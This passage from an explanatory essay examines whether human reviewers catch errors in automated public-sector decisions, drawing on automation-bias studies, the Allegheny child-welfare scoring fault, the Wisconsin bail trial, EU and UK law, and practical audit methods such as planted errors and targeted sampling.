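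The benefit is still paid in advance, and families must repay any excess. The tax administration's benefits service stopped its intensive checks in 2020 because of the scandal and began to restart them in phases only in 2025. Even so, Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) reports 576,000 high repayment demands across all Dutch income-dependent benefits in 2024. The rules can therefore leave families with large, unexpected bills even without intensive fraud checks. The demands don't show that the old injustice has returned, since people whose income rose during the year may owe the money.

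The government plans to replace the childcare benefit with direct payments to childcare organisations, so parents would no longer risk having to repay an advance. It has promised parliament a reform agenda by the end of 2026, but the political decisions will come after that.

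## Whether human reviewers notice what the machine gets wrong

Robodebt's staff had to use the faulty calculation whether or not they noticed its errors. Many other organisations let reviewers overrule the machine, but those reviewers can protect people only if they notice when it is wrong.

Automation bias can lead a reviewer into two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker closes a hostel resident's application on the software's recommendation even though his letter explaining the delay is in the file. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, a caseworker who relies on the software to flag contradictory answers may overlook a contradiction that it missed.

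A reviewer may approve a wrong decision for reasons other than automation bias. She might have made the same mistake alone, or the file might lack the evidence that would have corrected her. If the hostel resident's file doesn't mention his post, even a very alert caseworker will probably close it. To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided without the machine and what she could have known.

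*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, tests only whether experts reach different decisions about the same applicant when they see different scores, so it doesn't need to establish who was right. It describes the effect of scores on experts in earlier research as real but "highly contextual", and the studies below differ widely.

### Doctors who saw wrong suggestions

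Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
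|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong, although they had the image in front of them. But the table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may be due to right suggestions helping. The study also didn't test a real product, and a hospital might soon stop using one that was wrong 30% of the time. A more reliable product could still be dangerous if it made radiologists less watchful.

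*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another experiment, in which 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no AI advice. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. The researchers found no differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but this doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong assessment. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial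 intelligence use for psychologists* describes another randomised study, in which doctors using a language model showed automation bias when the model was wrong.

### A fault in the child-welfare scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave child-protection staff wrong scores for real children, which researchers could not ethically have done as an experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the county's records to find out whether staff had followed those scores.

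People phone the county's hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016 they also saw a score from 1 to 20 for the estimated risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home or that someone would report the family again. If the score for removal reached 18, the software labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

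The fault made some database queries return zero when they should have returned facts about the family. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction and excluded cases where the law gave workers no choice.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they got it, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of cases with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more, up from 58% before.

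The call workers didn't follow the tool blindly, though. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. They were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families decided to offer services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the call workers were right to worry.

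The workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. Except in the top band, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones, perhaps because they feared missing an abused child more than sending an investigator unnecessarily. Even in that band, they investigated 57% of the cases labelled mandatory by mistake. Most wrong scores were close to the correct ones, though, so some of these investigations may have been reasonable.

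De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons for the workers' success: they had heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who start after a tool arrives may not do as well, as we would expect from the argument about moral deskilling. The study is retrospective, so it can't show which of these conditions made the difference. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the model's own corrected output, which could also have been wrong about the child.

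The workers often compensated for the fault but apparently never discovered it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, but might also have trusted those facts and stopped opening the original records.

### Following the advice that fits

Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it by giving people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They found no automation bias, because participants followed the prediction about equally whether they thought it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This definition of automation bias is demanding, since people who trusted both sources too much would also count as unbiased.

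A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. A third experiment repeated the design with Dutch civil servants instead, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and found no such selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

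Selective adherence can make decisions less fair with a human reviewer than with the software alone. Suppose the software wrongly refuses ten Dutch applicants and ten applicants of foreign origin. If the reviewer corrects eight of the refusals in the first group but only three in the second, two Dutch applicants and seven of foreign origin remain wrongly refused.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers correct a machine's discrimination. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. The Commission's EU Policy Lab first reported that participants largely ignored the advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024), and later that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not the system was fair (EU Policy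 Lab, 2025). These summaries are consistent if participants usually ignored the advice but sometimes followed it, whichever system it came from.

The participants gave little sign of noticing which system discriminated, but it may have been very hard to detect. If software ranks a woman just below a similar man, a recruiter can't tell from that one ranking whether her sex affected it. This kind of discrimination shows up over many cases, but a reviewer sees them one at a time.

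HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants repeatedly chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations indicated their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first round, and in later rounds they received neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. Their choices reflected the bias in the recommendations. With four equally qualified candidates for three places, participants had to leave out someone qualified, so they could follow the recommendation without choosing a weaker candidate and save themselves the trouble of deciding. Real shortlists often include candidates who are almost equally qualified.

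### Judges who disagreed with the tool

In the Wisconsin trial, a risk tool's advice didn't make judges' bail decisions more accurate. The trial also shows how much the judges deferred to the tool. The researchers calculated the tool's recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only some, so they could see how often judges made the same decision without seeing it.

| Tool's recommendation | Judges agreed without seeing it | Judges agreed after seeing it |
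|---|---|---|
| Release without a deposit | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |

Overall, judges disagreed with the tool in 30% of cases when they hadn't seen its advice and in 24% when they had (calculated from counts reported by Ben-Michael and colleagues). They clearly weren't automatically accepting its advice. But agreement increased most when the tool recommended cash bail, and its main weakness was recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

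A small average effect can hide larger effects on particular groups. An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found suggestive evidence that the tool made decisions more lenient for women regardless of their risk, and stricter for men it rated as risky. It found no substantial effect on racial differences.

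Judges elsewhere seem fairly independent too. *Man and machine* concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges have more authority than most reviewers, and they decide in public under their own names. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which having to answer to others reduced automation bias. A caseworker whose name appears only in a log may be less inclined to disagree with the machine.

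### When a reviewer makes the result better

A reviewer who often disagrees with a machine doesn't necessarily improve its decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI system alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision.

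The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

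Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A reviewer improves on the machine's accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Out of 100 birds, the AI alone got 27 wrong, while people and the AI together got 10 wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, people introduced four more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

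Accuracy may not be the right measure for a benefits office, though. Suppose its software gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right. A caseworker corrects 20 of the 50 errors but changes 30 right decisions to wrong ones, so the number of errors rises to 60. If the 20 people she helped would have lost their whole income, and her 30 mistakes were small overpayments, the office should still want her there. Vaccaro and colleagues state that their conclusion concerns only the kinds of performance the researchers measured.

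The results varied widely between experiments, all of which predate today's AI systems. If AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, reviewers will more often be less accurate than the AI they check, as the people judging the hotel reviews were. A caseworker may be less accurate than the software on ordinary files and still know something about hostels that isn't in any data. She would help most if the office could send her only the files where that knowledge matters, but only three of the experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance.

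### Too little time and too little authority

Reviewers can't catch errors in decisions they don't have time to examine. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, points out that military systems can greatly increase the number of possible targets while cutting the time for each decision from hours to minutes or seconds. People may still approve every strike, but it is unclear how much control they have at that speed.

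When an organisation claims that a person reviews every decision, outsiders can check the claim by dividing the reviewers' working time by the number of decisions. Suppose two reviewers each work 130 hours a month and together approve 20,000 decisions. They have about 47 seconds for each decision. Reading an applicant's letters takes at least two minutes, so they can't be reading most of them.

Some of the reviews may have been careful despite the average. The two reviewers could pass 19,000 simple cases in ten seconds each and still have over 12 minutes for each of the other 1,000. This works only if they can recognise a difficult case in ten seconds. They would probably pass the hostel resident's file as simple, since it records a letter, a deadline and no reply.

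More time doesn't guarantee that people will step in. The column describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. It adds that many people trust machines even after being warned not to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more qualified, saying that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the outcome.

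Some reviewers notice a problem but can't correct it. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust pupils' grades. About 40% of pupils received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the EDPS notes that this disproportionately affected those from disadvantaged backgrounds. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

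A reviewer may also hesitate to overrule the software because she alone would be blamed if it turned out to be right, whereas part of the blame falls on the software if she follows it and it is wrong. In Poland, managers discouraged job advisers from overriding the software for fear of scrutiny. A low override rate in such an office is poor evidence of whether staff have noticed errors.

### Laws that depend on a reviewer

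Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Because of the word "solely", an organisation may be able to avoid the rule by giving a person some part in the decision.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The rule can therefore apply to the agency even when someone at the bank signs the refusal.

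Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the quality of oversight for high-risk systems. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) explains that it covers awareness of a system's limitations and of automation bias, and the ability to disregard, override or stop the system's output where appropriate. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Awareness alone is probably weak protection if people trust machines even after a warning.

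In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that having a person in the loop doesn't by itself make human involvement meaningful. It argued that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the machine's output. The committee called for an AI bill, prior approval of high-risk systems and an independent oversight body, but the government hasn't made these proposals law.

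Crick, who advises a UK government department on science but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on her view. He also thinks oversight has to include the person the decision affects. Someone who was refused benefits can hardly challenge software's role in the decision if he doesn't know it had one.

### Whether a weak reviewer is better than none

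Ben Green (not the Green who wrote about moral deskilling) thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he reviews 41 such policies and argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight they require. He cites experiments in which algorithms made people's predictions more accurate overall, but people were usually wrong about when to depart from the advice. People could also introduce racial bias of their own.

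If that is right, requiring a human reviewer may help keep a bad system in use. A minister can answer critics by saying that a human makes the final decision, and the agency can buy software that it couldn't have defended without a reviewer. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer, who becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person held responsible for a failure they had little power to prevent.

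Removing human reviewers may be worse than keeping reviewers who miss errors. When Allegheny County's software labelled families mandatory for investigation by mistake, hotline workers spared 43% of them. The county would have investigated them all if it had fully automated its decisions. Crick also cites work by Crootof and colleagues on other roles people can play in automated systems, such as slowing a decision down, explaining it or answering for it, even if they rarely catch an error.

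Ben Green's argument still holds against this reply. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. He isn't proposing that they run flawed systems without human review. Once a system is in use, a reviewer who catches some errors is better than no reviewer, provided she doesn't introduce more serious ones. But her presence is a poor reason to approve the system, and an agency that wants to count her as a safeguard should have to report how many errors she catches.

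### Finding out what reviewers catch

Having reviewers decide before they see a machine's output can make them less dependent on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, summarises earlier research in which deciding first reduced people's over-reliance. Of the remedies considered here, this one has the best direct support, but it takes time. If the benefits office had staff judge 100 of its 1,000 monthly files this way, at 30 minutes each, they would need 50 hours a month. Their answers would also show how often they agree with the software when it hasn't influenced them.

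Explanations are a less dependable remedy. The EDPS wants systems to give their reasons and a confidence score. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Showing reviewers the applicant's letter next to the proposed decision might therefore help more than adding a paragraph that defends the decision.

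Offices can also plant files with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. The evidence that this keeps reviewers alert is indirect. Researchers have found that people monitor a machine better when its reliability varies than when it stays the same, and planted errors would make it appear to vary. The method is more certain to be useful for measuring how well reviewers catch errors, since managers rarely know how many real ones their staff have missed.

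Small tests give a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch eight of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 40%, but their real rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. If they catch 24 of 60, the range narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. The office should ask reviewers to record their doubts as well as their overrides. If they doubted 15 of the 20 files but changed only eight, they need more authority more than training.

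Planted errors can cover only problems that somebody has thought of, and nobody in the benefits office thought of the hostel. A full review of a sample of decisions can reveal unfamiliar problems if the reviewer gathers the facts again instead of rereading the file, which for a closed application means phoning the applicant.

Whether reviewers notice a mistake depends heavily on which files they sample. If the office fully reviewed 15 of its 1,000 files at random each month, it would have only about a one in six chance of including any of the 12 hostel residents whose applications it closed. If it drew the 15 from the 60 applications closed for lack of a reply, it would include three of them on average, and almost certainly at least one. Two or three conversations about the warden's post might prompt someone to ask about the hostel. This method also takes modest effort, but it relies on the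 office knowing which decisions do the most damage when they are wrong.

What reviewers learn has to reach someone who can change the system. Allegheny's workers compensated for wrong scores while the fault continued, and Colorado's caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around wrong rules. In Australia, the government repeatedly lost tribunal cases but kept using income averaging. In each case, people corrected individual decisions but not their cause, although none of these cases tested a better procedure.

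An office could record the reason for every successful appeal and every override, and require the system's designers to examine any rule that led to three of these corrections. If the fourteen-day rule closed 12 hostel residents' applications each month and one resident a month appealed successfully, the designers would have to examine the rule in the third month, after it had closed 36 applications. Caseworkers' overrides could trigger the review sooner, and they don't depend on an applicant knowing that he can appeal.
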